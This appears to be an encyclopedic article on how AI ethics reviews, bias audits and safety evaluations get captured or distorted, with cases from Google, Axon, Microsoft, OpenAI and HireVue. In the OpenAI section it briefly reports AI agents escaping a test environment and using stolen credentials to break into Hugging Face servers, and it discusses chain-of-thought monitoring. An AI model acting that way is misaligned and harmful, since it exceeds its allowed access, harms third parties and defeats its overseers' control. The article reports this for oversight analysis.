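# Capture and distortion of AI ethics evaluations

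## What is an ethics evaluation of AI, and what does it mean to capture or distort one?

An ethics evaluation of AI is a structured judgement of whether an AI system, or the organisation that makes or uses it, meets ethical, rights or safety standards. Such evaluations developed alongside many sets of written principles. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, Luciano Floridi (2019) counted more than 70 sets of recommendations on the ethics of AI from the previous two years, and argued that the debate should move on to how to apply them. Applying them partly means having someone check whether they are met, and employers, regulators, courts and customers then rely on what the checker reports.

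The organisation being assessed, called the auditee, often chooses and pays the evaluator and supplies the evidence. This makes capture possible, meaning influence by the auditee that leads an evaluator or rule-maker to serve the auditee's interest instead of the public's. Distortion is broader and covers any difference between the published result and what a competent, independent and fully informed evaluator would have reported. Its causes include capture, careless work and missing data.

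Five kinds of evaluation are common.

| Kind | Who usually does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board review | A committee of employees, outsiders or both | Advice on a project or policy, less often a binding decision |
| Impact assessment | The developer, or the company or public agency that plans to use the system | A document on who could suffer harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it |
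| Bias audit | A specialist firm, an in-house team or academic researchers | Statistics that compare outcomes between groups, such as women and men |
| Model safety evaluation | The laboratory that built the model, sometimes with a contractor or a government institute | Test results on dangerous abilities and behaviour |
| Conformity assessment under product law | The manufacturer, or an outside body with legal authority to certify | A declaration or certificate that the product meets the legal requirements for sale |

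The word "audit" is especially confusing because people use it for several of these. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, defines it by method, as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms. Auditors may feed data into a system and study its outputs (a technology-oriented audit) or examine how the company manages quality and risk (a process-oriented audit). A model can pass a technical test even if its maker has no procedure for repeating the test after the next update. Mökander warns that without a shared meaning of "audit", outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a system has had one.

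The evaluator's independence from the auditee also matters. In a first-party review, an organisation reviews itself. A contractor or business partner does a second-party review, and an outsider with no stake in the result does a third-party review. A firm that takes payment from the auditee and hopes for more is therefore a second party, regardless of how it is described publicly.

Some outsiders don't need the auditee's permission. Mökander gives the example of an experiment, published in 2004, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar fictitious résumés under white-sounding and black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The employers could not influence the design or prepare for the test.

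### Six steps, and how a result bends at each

Every evaluation has six steps: scope, choice of evaluator, access, measurement, report and consequence. In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a hiring tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and identifies which applicants recruiters should call. A retail chain wants assurance that the tool treats women and men alike, so the software company arranges a bias audit.

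The vendor first sets the audit's *scope*. The tool filters out anyone with more than two years out of work, and a model scores the rest. The vendor orders an audit of "the scoring model". The filter has already removed women who took several years off to raise children, so the auditor's findings will cover only the people who passed it.

The *choice of evaluator* can also distort an evaluation. Three firms bid for the job. One asks about the filter, quotes for the extra work, and loses to a cheaper firm that didn't ask. The vendor has selected for a lack of curiosity without bribing anyone, and the winner wants the contract again next year.

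For *access*, the auditor needs records of real applications. The vendor has thirty client companies but hands over data from only the two with the most even results on its internal dashboard. According to Mökander, safety auditors in other fields depend on the auditee's active cooperation and often struggle to get the evidence they need, and AI auditors can expect the same, since intellectual property rights and privacy law tend to restrict what they see.

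At the *measurement* stage, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. The data cover 1,000 men and 1,000 women. At a cut-off score of 50, the tool passes 600 men and 540 women, so the ratio is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90. The recruiters actually use a cut-off of 70, which passes 300 men and 210 women, so the ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The auditor reports the ratio at 50 as the headline figure, because 50 is the default in the vendor's manual, and puts the ratio at 70 in an appendix.

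The next stage is the *report*. The contract lets the vendor remove confidential information before publication, and the vendor regards cut-off scores as a trade secret, so it removes the appendix. The vendor's website now carries a single page with the figure 0.90 and the words "independently audited".

The last step is *consequence*. The retail chain files the page. Nobody there is responsible for comparing it with how recruiters use the tool, and the chain has no agreed threshold for dropping the tool. If the ratio on the page had been 0.70, the chain would still have started using the tool on the same Monday.

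The figure of 0.90 is correct, but a reader who has only the page can check little beyond the division. Fixing one step wouldn't fix the others. A scrupulous auditor who used the right cut-off would still have studied only two of the thirty clients and missed the filter. The early steps are probably more dangerous, because a reader can't tell from the report that a question was never asked.

### Washing, theatre and plain drift

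The website could show the same 0.90 even if nobody was at fault. A different team might run the filter, and the person who placed the order might have forgotten about it. Perhaps only two clients record applicants' sex. The manual's default may have looked like the neutral choice, and a lawyer may have cut the appendix out of habit.

Drift is a series of small, convenient, defensible choices that favor the auditee because its own people make most of them. Deliberate manipulation has a different motive, but outsiders often can't tell the two apart. If watchdogs wait for proof of bad faith, they will miss a good deal of distortion. Critics who infer bad faith from a flattering number will sometimes accuse honest people.

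Three other terms describe what organisations do with evaluations, and the invented vendor could be guilty of any of these practices without having captured its auditor.

- Ethics washing means presenting ethical commitments or reviews as binding when they do not constrain what the organisation does. The vendor would be doing it if it advertised an ethics panel with power over product launches, and the panel had no such power.
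- Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to claim that a system has passed scrutiny as a whole. "Independently audited" does this for the filter, which no auditor ever saw.
- Compliance theatre means carrying out the visible steps of a review without the effect that the review exists to have. Here the retail chain is the guilty party, with its filing cabinet.

The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, defines washing differently, as the practice of "feigning ethical consideration" to improve one's image. This makes the intention to deceive part of the definition. The institute also quotes its fellows Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach on the illusory reassurance that washing creates, which is an effect rather than an intention. An outsider can at least investigate the effect by using records to check whether a commitment ever stopped or changed anything, but usually can't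 tell from them whether the people who wrote it were sincere.

### Older theories of the same problem

Most of the theory behind these terms predates AI, and the part about capture began with governments. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Only the state may coerce, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hinder substitute products or fix prices. A small group of firms with a lot at stake will organise to get such favours, while members of the much larger public each lose so little that they have little reason even to find out. Stigler gives the example of Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more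 and so competed with the trains.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in Stigler's article, and that political scientists had written about industries manipulating their regulators since the 1950s. They also think Stigler's "as a rule" is too strong, because businesses often fight regulation and lose. Their most useful objection is about his evidence. Stigler found that states with longer rail hauls set looser limits on truck weight, and took this as a sign of the railways' influence, since trucks threatened them less on long routes. But those states may have had fewer people per square mile, in which case heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people and looser limits would have served the public too.

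The same caution applies to a clean audit. Both capture and a good product would produce a result that suits the company, so telling them apart requires looking at the steps that led to the result. Capturing an AI evaluator can also be simpler than any capture Stigler describes, because a company that hires its own evaluator doesn't have to win over a legislature first.

A sociological theory from the 1970s holds that organisations adopt formal structures, such as a safety department or a complaints procedure, partly because the outside world expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and support even if they don't improve the work. Daily practice diverges from them, because following general rules to the letter would often get in the way of the job. This separation is called decoupling. The theory also predicts that organisations that depend on outside confidence will keep inspection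 rare and ceremonial, because a real inspection might expose the gap. Accreditors and trustees tend to go along with this, and most of the people involved act in good faith.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 opinions in American federal employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated from the mere presence of such structures, including grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. They did so most readily when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the law required a ruling on something unobservable, such as the employer's intent. The sociologist and legal scholar Lauren Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for this process, in which organisations devise their own signs of compliance and courts gradually adopt those signs as the meaning of the law.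 The result is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation's signs of compliance satisfy the law whether or not its conduct does.

*The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Frank Dobbin's review of Edelman's book on the subject, traces how courts came to accept harassment grievance procedures. Judges at first mentioned them occasionally, then treated them as relevant, and in two 1998 decisions the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence. Dobbin concludes that symbolic measures survive because of "evidence that they work in court".

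This deference seems to have affected who won. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining whether they were adequate. The effect was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise leaned towards plaintiffs. The study analysed the same body of cases further, so it isn't independent confirmation, and a judge who already favours the employer may cite the grievance procedure afterwards to justify the decision. Some structures do work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which agreements that held employers to concrete goals and timetables increased the numbers of women and minority managers, while diversity training and similar measures did little. An AI audit certificate could play the same role as the grievance procedure, especially where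 a court or a customer can't see directly how a model reaches its decisions.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described financial auditing as a "ritual of verification". Auditors do look into possible fraud, but their primary function, in Mökander's summary, is to produce comfort. Mökander views this fairly favourably because regular and transparent procedures can help parties with competing interests trust one another. A less favourable reading is that an auditor can provide comfort without finding out very much. Power also noted that an auditor has to stay independent of the auditee even though audits work best when the two collaborate, a tension that no reform quite removes. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power replied to critics of the thesis with a model of the audit trail as a formative process, which suggests that keeping records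 for an auditor changes the organisation that keeps them.

Floridi's 2019 article brought much of this to digital technology, with a list of five malpractices and a remedy for each.

- *Ethics shopping* is mixing and matching principles from the many on offer so as to justify what the organisation already does. Floridi's remedy is a clear, shared public standard.
- *Ethics bluewashing* is making misleading claims or taking superficial measures in order to look more ethical than one is. Floridi includes the setting up of advisory groups that lack power or are insufficiently critical, and prescribes transparency, education and eventually certification.
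- *Ethics lobbying* is exploiting ethics to delay, revise, replace or avoid good and necessary legislation, or its enforcement. The cure is to pass and enforce the law anyway, and to expose the lobbying.
- *Ethics dumping* is doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home and then importing the results. A company might train face recognition on personal data in a country with weak privacy law, then sell the product in the European Union. Floridi wants tighter ethical control of research funding, and certificates of where a product came from.
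- *Ethics shirking* is doing less and less ethical work in places where the return on it seems, mistakenly, to be low. The remedy is to settle who is responsible for what.

Shopping distorts an evaluation at the scope step, because the choice of standard largely determines the result. Lobbying affects the consequence. Dumping and shirking are harder to assign to a step because they concern places where a proper evaluation may never happen. Shirking is also the only item on the list that easily fits drift, since it rests on a mistaken belief. Floridi proposed the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines as the public standard that would make shopping harder. He disclosed his membership of the expert group that wrote them and of Google's 2019 advisory council, which the company had already closed.

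### From "ethics" to "safety"

The leading AI laboratories now talk mostly about safety. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. The article with the most mentions of ethics announces that OpenAI has appointed a chief compliance officer, and the word appears because it was part of the officer's job title at Uber.

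Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), and they see significant ethics washing. The word counts support a narrower conclusion, because the website never had much talk of ethics to replace. In 2019, "ethics" appeared twice, against 121 mentions of safety. Mentions of safety rose from 24 in 2021 to 687 in 2024, though these are raw totals and a company that publishes more will use most words more. Word counts can also mislead because a word can have a technical meaning. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017 because in reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. Counts can also miss relevant work, since a company can test its models for discrimination under the heading of safety without writing "ethics".

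The choice of word may still affect what gets evaluated. Wilfley and colleagues argue that "safety" favours staff who work on technical risk and compliance, and marginalises questions of justice and the people a system affects. If they are right, the word fixes part of the scope before an evaluation begins. OpenAI used ethics language more in research papers and reports, where 31 of 180 contained it, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors.

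Safety evaluations belong in the same inquiry as ethics boards and bias audits because they involve the same kind of judgement under the same pressures. A laboratory that tests whether its own model would help somebody build a weapon decides what to test, who gets access and how much to publish. The hiring vendor made the same decisions with much less money at stake.

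## Can a company's own ethics board or ethics staff restrain it?

When a company reviews its own AI, the reviewers are either advisers it has invited or staff it employs. They can see a product long before outsiders do, while it is still fairly cheap to change. But the company can ignore their advice, dissolve their committee or dismiss them, and technology companies have done all three.

### Google's council and Axon's board

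On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight outside members would help the company apply its published AI principles to problems such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. They were unpaid and would meet four times a year. Google's research and product teams were free to ignore their recommendations.

The council lasted nine days. According to the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University withdrew almost at once, writing that it was not the right forum for him. More than 2,400 Google employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past comments they called anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Google dissolved the whole council, saying it couldn't work as intended "in the current environment".

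Ben Wagner, a researcher in Vienna, saw the council as part of a trend of ethics washing, in which companies use ethics to avoid regulation. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had planned to stay on the council, disagreed. She argued that companies like Google have a practical reason to seek advice, because they worry about liability and need to show that they did their best to build a product properly. That reason is weaker than it looks, because a company can cite its council in court whether or not it followed the council's advice, much as employers have done with grievance procedures.

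Google closed the council before it gave any advice, so nobody can check whether the company would have listened. Council members could only resign, but protest did change Google's decisions. The petition helped to end the council in little over a week, and earlier employee protests had led Google to drop a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept its AI ethics board for much longer. It set up the board in 2018 with members from computer science, law, civil liberties and policing. In its first report, published in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. The board published a second report that year on cameras that read vehicle number plates.

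The relationship broke down over drones armed with Tasers. Axon had asked the board about a small pilot in which police would use one only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, along with live camera surveillance. The board hadn't reviewed this plan, which went well beyond the pilot it had rejected, and its members had pleaded with Axon not to announce it.

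Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. Smith said the school drone was an idea, not a product, and regretted that the members had left before the company could answer their questions.

The drone decision is a much stronger test of the board's influence than the 2019 decision. Axon gave up little in 2019, because a face recognition feature that misidentified people in shaky, badly lit footage would have caused trouble for its customers too. The chief executive wanted the drone, and the board's advice against it failed. Even the 2019 decision was temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. This doesn't by itself contradict the board's advice, since the board had objected partly because of accuracy, but the people who had set that condition were no longer there to judge whether Axon had met it.

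| | Google's council (2019) | Axon's board (2018–2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members? | Google | Axon |
| What did the company have to submit? | No fixed list; Google would choose the questions | Axon consulted the board on products in development, but announced the school drone without its review |
| Was the advice public? | The council never gave any | Yes, in published reports and, at the end, a resignation statement |
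| Could members veto a product? | No | No |

Neither body could stop a launch, but Axon's board could publish its advice. Reporters could therefore report the eight-to-four vote alongside the announcement, and the company had to explain itself. If the advice had been confidential, the public would have heard only that Axon had an ethics board and was planning a drone. It's hard to say how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because the plan also drew wide public criticism.

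### What happens to ethics staff

A board that meets every few months can't follow the daily decisions that shape a product, but employees can, at least in principle. Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila studied what happens when employees try. They interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics, including employees, academics and consultants, and observed industry workshops and training programmes. *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research and policy, reports that 21 of the 25 had worked on responsible AI inside companies, many at more than one. The companies had between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Smart was a researcher at Google, and Stanford HAI partly funded the study.

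Ali and her co-authors expected to find ethics policies disconnected from daily work, and they did. Senior managers announced principles, while separate product teams decided what to build. Ali compares this to a school principal who sets a policy but has little control over what teachers do in their classrooms. Ethics staff had to go from team to team and persuade each one to use their services, so the researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs". The staff made progress with some teams and none with others.

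In these accounts, products reached the public without proper review for ordinary reasons, and nobody had to suppress a finding or falsify a test. Some product teams didn't want to work with the ethics staff, who had no authority to insist. Others brought them in so close to launch that there was time or support for only a few of the necessary fixes. Some teams thought fairness would conflict with goals such as user engagement. When ethics staff asked to delay a launch, the manager in charge could refuse.

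Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on the same study, describes two more obstacles. Companies reward staff by metrics, and ethical improvement is hard to measure. They also often reorganise teams, which cuts ethics staff off from the colleagues who know the product. This especially hurts people without formal authority, because they rely mostly on personal relationships.

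The risk of raising a concern therefore falls on the person who raises it. An engineer who ships on time gets a measurable reward, while an ethics worker who asks for a delay uses up goodwill and can't easily prove afterwards that the delay prevented harm. The policy brief describes the risks to these workers as significant and calls for government regulation to protect them, which overlaps with proposals for whistleblower law.

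Some companies had a more formal procedure. A product team would complete an impact assessment early on, and the ethics team would review it. If the product was for a sensitive use, such as decisions about bail or sentencing, both teams would examine whether it might treat some groups unfairly. If they found that it might, the ethics team stayed involved from start to finish. Ali favours this approach because rules spare ethics staff from persuading everybody, though she warns that it can turn into box-checking, where a product team takes the steps it is willing to take and skips the ones that require hard thought. Some interviewees suggested bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem.

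The study's twenty-five interviews give evidence of how ethics reviews fail, but they can't establish how often this happens. People who feel thwarted may also be more willing to talk, and the managers who overruled them might remember the same meetings differently.

Microsoft's ethics and society team relied on persuasion and was vulnerable to reorganisation. It helped product teams turn the company's AI principles into design decisions. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. Microsoft cut the rest in early 2023, during wider layoffs and while it was hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products. The company replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules and policies, and that it had increased its overall spending on responsible AI. Both accounts can be true,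 because a company can employ more people to write rules while losing those who helped designers apply them to particular products.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in August 2026. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed a Financial Times report that the company had divided its preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team, and said that its research leaders on biological, chemical and cyber risks and on AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Knowing whether the people who now do the assessments can still delay a release would do more to settle the disagreement than knowing whom they report to.

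### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from internet text. Google was building such models for its own products. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She replied with conditions, including an explanation of who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minority staff in an email to an internal group. In December Google ended her employment with immediate effect.

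Google treated this as a resignation, which it accepted, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her supporters answered that Google often approved papers at short notice and that complaints about missing references belonged in academic peer review. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, later apologised that her departure had led some employees to doubt their place at Google, but he did not concede that the decision was wrong.

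Mitchell lost her job in February 2021. She had been searching her work email for evidence about how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

Google objected to the content of Gebru's paper, so the company was judging research that reflected badly on its own business. Dean may have been right about the missing references, but an ordinary reviewer who asks for references doesn't control the author's job. In Mitchell's case, Google relied on a data rule that any large company would have. An outsider can't tell whether Google would have enforced it as strictly against someone who wasn't gathering evidence about the company.

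### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

The same difficulty arose at OpenAI, this time over contact with an outside evaluator. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let researchers from the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, published a detailed report in late August.

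The investigators worked under constraints, and they called the investigation "brief". In a September letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the operation. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access", which would let them work inside the company.

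About two and a half weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, as the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, Mikita Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

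OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company repeated the charge a week later, after the three had published a letter. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes this later statement, in which OpenAI wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the company's claim that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

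The former employees give three separate accounts. Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni says that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models monitorable. Developers can currently read much of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and use it to catch bad behaviour. Some ways of building models would make that reasoning harder to read. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, that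 Balesni had coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Neither side's version of Wang's case involves evaluators. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting work, and the IT department did not remove it when she asked. Her messages and the executive's arrived in one inbox with nothing to distinguish them. She opened a sensitive one by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

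In the letter, the three also respond to rumours inside the company. They deny being the source of a 1 September article about the monitorability of Astra, OpenAI's new model. They also mention an allegation about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI ever put the allegation to them.

The two sides agree on several facts. OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time, and two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak's job included talking to METR. Wang could read an executive's email and opened at least one message that she shouldn't have seen. The two sides also say they support the same policy. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company, to preserve the monitorability of its models, and to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an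 unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

By 9 October, OpenAI had not said what information anyone had disclosed, to whom, or which rule this broke. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. An employer may have good legal reasons for keeping personnel matters private, but until OpenAI gives these details, outsiders can't check its account or that of the people it dismissed.

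*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing it. This fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard, but it goes further than the evidence allows, because it doesn't fit Wang's case and OpenAI has never publicly given contact with METR as its reason for the firings.

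#### Why contact with an evaluator is so sensitive

An outside evaluator often doesn't know which records exist. Suppose METR had asked for logs from the agreed week, and its contact at OpenAI knew that the agents' behaviour made sense only in light of something that had happened ten days earlier. A helpful contact would mention it, but a strict reading of the confidentiality rules might forbid even that, because the existence of the earlier logs is itself non-public. Mentioning it could count as good cooperation or as a leak, depending on who reads the rules and when.

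Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was working out its internal policies "in real time". OpenAI says the policies are clear. If Korbak and colleagues are right, staff had to guess where the limit was. The next employee who deals with an evaluator may then clear every answer with a lawyer and volunteer nothing, which would make the evaluator's report less informative even though nobody had ordered anyone to hide anything.

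The company also has a real interest in controlling what staff disclose. A safety researcher may know how a model works, where its security is weak and other information rivals would pay for. Supporting safety doesn't entitle that person to decide alone what to disclose. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect staff who follow them and make breaches much easier to prove.

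AI companies have repeatedly cited leaks or data breaches when dismissing people who work on ethics or safety. Google gave such a reason for dismissing Mitchell. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one. A company that wanted to remove a critic could easily use a rule about handling information, since most employees have probably broken one at some point. But safety staff also handle unusually sensitive material and talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, so they would break such rules more often even if managers acted in good faith. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how the company treats the same breach by someone who has never criticised it.

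The three also say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, and the three are in a position to hear about it, but they are also parties to the dispute. Employees who believe OpenAI dismissed Korbak for close contact with an evaluator will avoid such contact, even if that was not the reason.

### Telling a working ethics office from a symbolic one

Motives are hard to establish from outside, so it makes sense to look at what an ethics office can do. One way is to use strategic contingency theory, a 1971 account of power inside organisations. It holds that a department has power when other departments depend on what it does, and that a department must meet three conditions to have this power.

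1. *It copes with uncertainty.* The department deals with unknowns that matter to the whole organisation. An ethics office would do this if it influenced decisions about products whose effects on users, regulators and the public are hard to predict.
2. *It is hard to replace.* The organisation can't easily get the same expertise elsewhere. Ethics staff who understand both the technology and the people it affects, and who can work with engineers, are fairly rare.
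3. *It is central.* Its work connects with that of many other departments, and the organisation's main business would soon suffer if it stopped.

Each condition is a matter of degree, but an ethics office that lacks any one of them entirely has no power and is merely symbolic, however able and sincere its members are. It may still do some good, for instance if a poster makes an engineer reconsider a decision, but a company that advertises it as a safeguard is promising more than that.

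Google's council did not meet the third condition, because no team's work depended on it. A company has little reason to make an ethics office central unless something forces it to. Customers might demand ethical products, a government might require an assessment before sale, or people the company can't do without might threaten to leave. The petition against the council was pressure of this last kind, although it opposed an ethics body rather than supporting one.

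Axon's board is harder to classify. It met the first condition in 2019, when Axon didn't know how the public would react to face recognition on body cameras and acted on the board's advice. On the second, Axon could find other advisers, and has since worked with a separate ethics and equity council, but it couldn't easily replace the credibility of people who were free to criticise it in public. A strict reading of the theory would still class the board as symbolic because it failed the third condition. No product needed the board's approval, and Axon went on selling Tasers and cameras after nine members had left.

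That verdict seems too harsh, because Axon did follow the board's advice on face recognition and paused the drone after the resignations. The three conditions measure how much a company depends on an office in its daily work, but much of the Axon board's influence came from its right to publish and its members' willingness to leave, both of which depended on an audience outside the company. This kind of power is real but clumsy, because members can resign in protest only once, and afterwards the company no longer has to listen to them.

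An ethics office with power can still fail to restrain its company. It may have too few people to cover a large one, or it may apply its principles only when no deadline is near. Executives may also co-opt it, so that it enforces consent rules for research subjects while helping to conceal misconduct elsewhere. An investigator should therefore ask for specific details about the office's work.

- Must some projects get the office's approval, and has it ever refused?
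- Do other teams comply with its decisions?
- How large are its budget and staff compared with those of the teams it reviews?
- Who can dismiss its members, and on what grounds?
- May current and former employees criticise the company openly?

A company that advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer such questions. Refusing is some evidence of ethics washing, but not proof, because the company may have an innocent reason. OpenAI, for example, can reasonably cite privacy when asked why it dismissed a particular employee, but privacy would be a poor excuse for not saying how many launches its safety staff have delayed.

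The most useful item on the list is probably the record of refusals, but it can be hard to interpret. An office that has never refused anything may have no power, or product teams may bring it only proposals that they have already fixed. How much a company gave up by following the advice is more informative than a simple count. Axon would look good on a simple count, because it followed its board's advice on face recognition and eventually paused the drone. But it overrode the board on the one proposal that its chief executive cared about most.

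### The case against "ethics bashing"

In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti used the term "ethics bashing" for dismissing corporate ethics altogether. A company that engages in ethics washing treats ethics as a set of instruments, such as boards, principles and stakeholder panels, which it can use for publicity. Bietti argued that critics who conclude that ethics is nothing but publicity repeat the company's mistake, because they accept the same definition of ethics.

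Bietti argues that critics misunderstand moral philosophy by treating it as a cover for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or an academic luxury when practical problems are pressing. She replies that ethics is inquiry into what people ought to do, and that it can be applied to companies, laws and protest movements. Anyone who calls Google's council a sham is relying on a view about what the company owed the public.

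Bietti's argument counts against dismissing everyone who does ethics work inside companies, though it does not defend boards that have no power. She accepts that companies use the language of ethics to resist regulation, and a critic can agree with her about philosophy and still want a law to replace every ethics panel in the industry. The Axon ethics board members who voted against the drone pilot and the staff who asked to delay a launch were making ethical judgements inside companies that could overrule them. If critics treat all such work as ethics washing, a company can close an ethics team that was getting in its way without harming its reputation.

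## What happens when a company buys its own audit?

An outside auditor usually works for a fee, and the company that pays it makes many of the decisions that shape the result. This can undermine the auditor's independence, which is the reason to give its verdict more weight than that of an internal ethics team that managers can overrule.

A company first decides whether to have an audit at all. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, told The Markup for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she loses jobs most often because the client's lawyers object. They fear that if she finds a problem the company can't fix, the company can no longer claim it didn't know. So the companies that do buy audits are probably those that expect to pass or have already had bad publicity.

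A company that goes ahead with an audit chooses the auditor. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an auditing firm called Parity before joining Twitter, estimated in 2021 that only 10 to 20 firms were reputable, and no standard specified what they had to do. The company also influences the scope and controls access to code, data and staff, as the vendor did in the hypothetical audit. It usually asks for confidentiality, and according to The Markup, nondisclosure agreements cover almost all audit reports, which prevents companies from comparing them. Chowdhury had turned down clients who insisted on reviewing her audits before publication.

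After the audit, the company writes the press release, and an auditor under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to correct it. The company also decides whether to rehire the auditor.

### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software that scores job applicants based on short games and their on-camera answers to interview questions. Some of its models also used applicants' facial movements. *In re HireVue*, a complaint to American regulators by the privacy group EPIC, alleged that the company falsely denied using face recognition and that its algorithm was opaque.

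In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of the software, a set of ready-made tests for people early in their careers. Each applicant received scores in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. The employer interviewed the highest scorers, rejected the lowest, and had a person review the rest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the work as "an extended conversation". ORCAA read HireVue's documents and asked HireVue's staff, a HireVue client, a fairness researcher, and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the tests might fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns, and HireVue listed the steps it would take.

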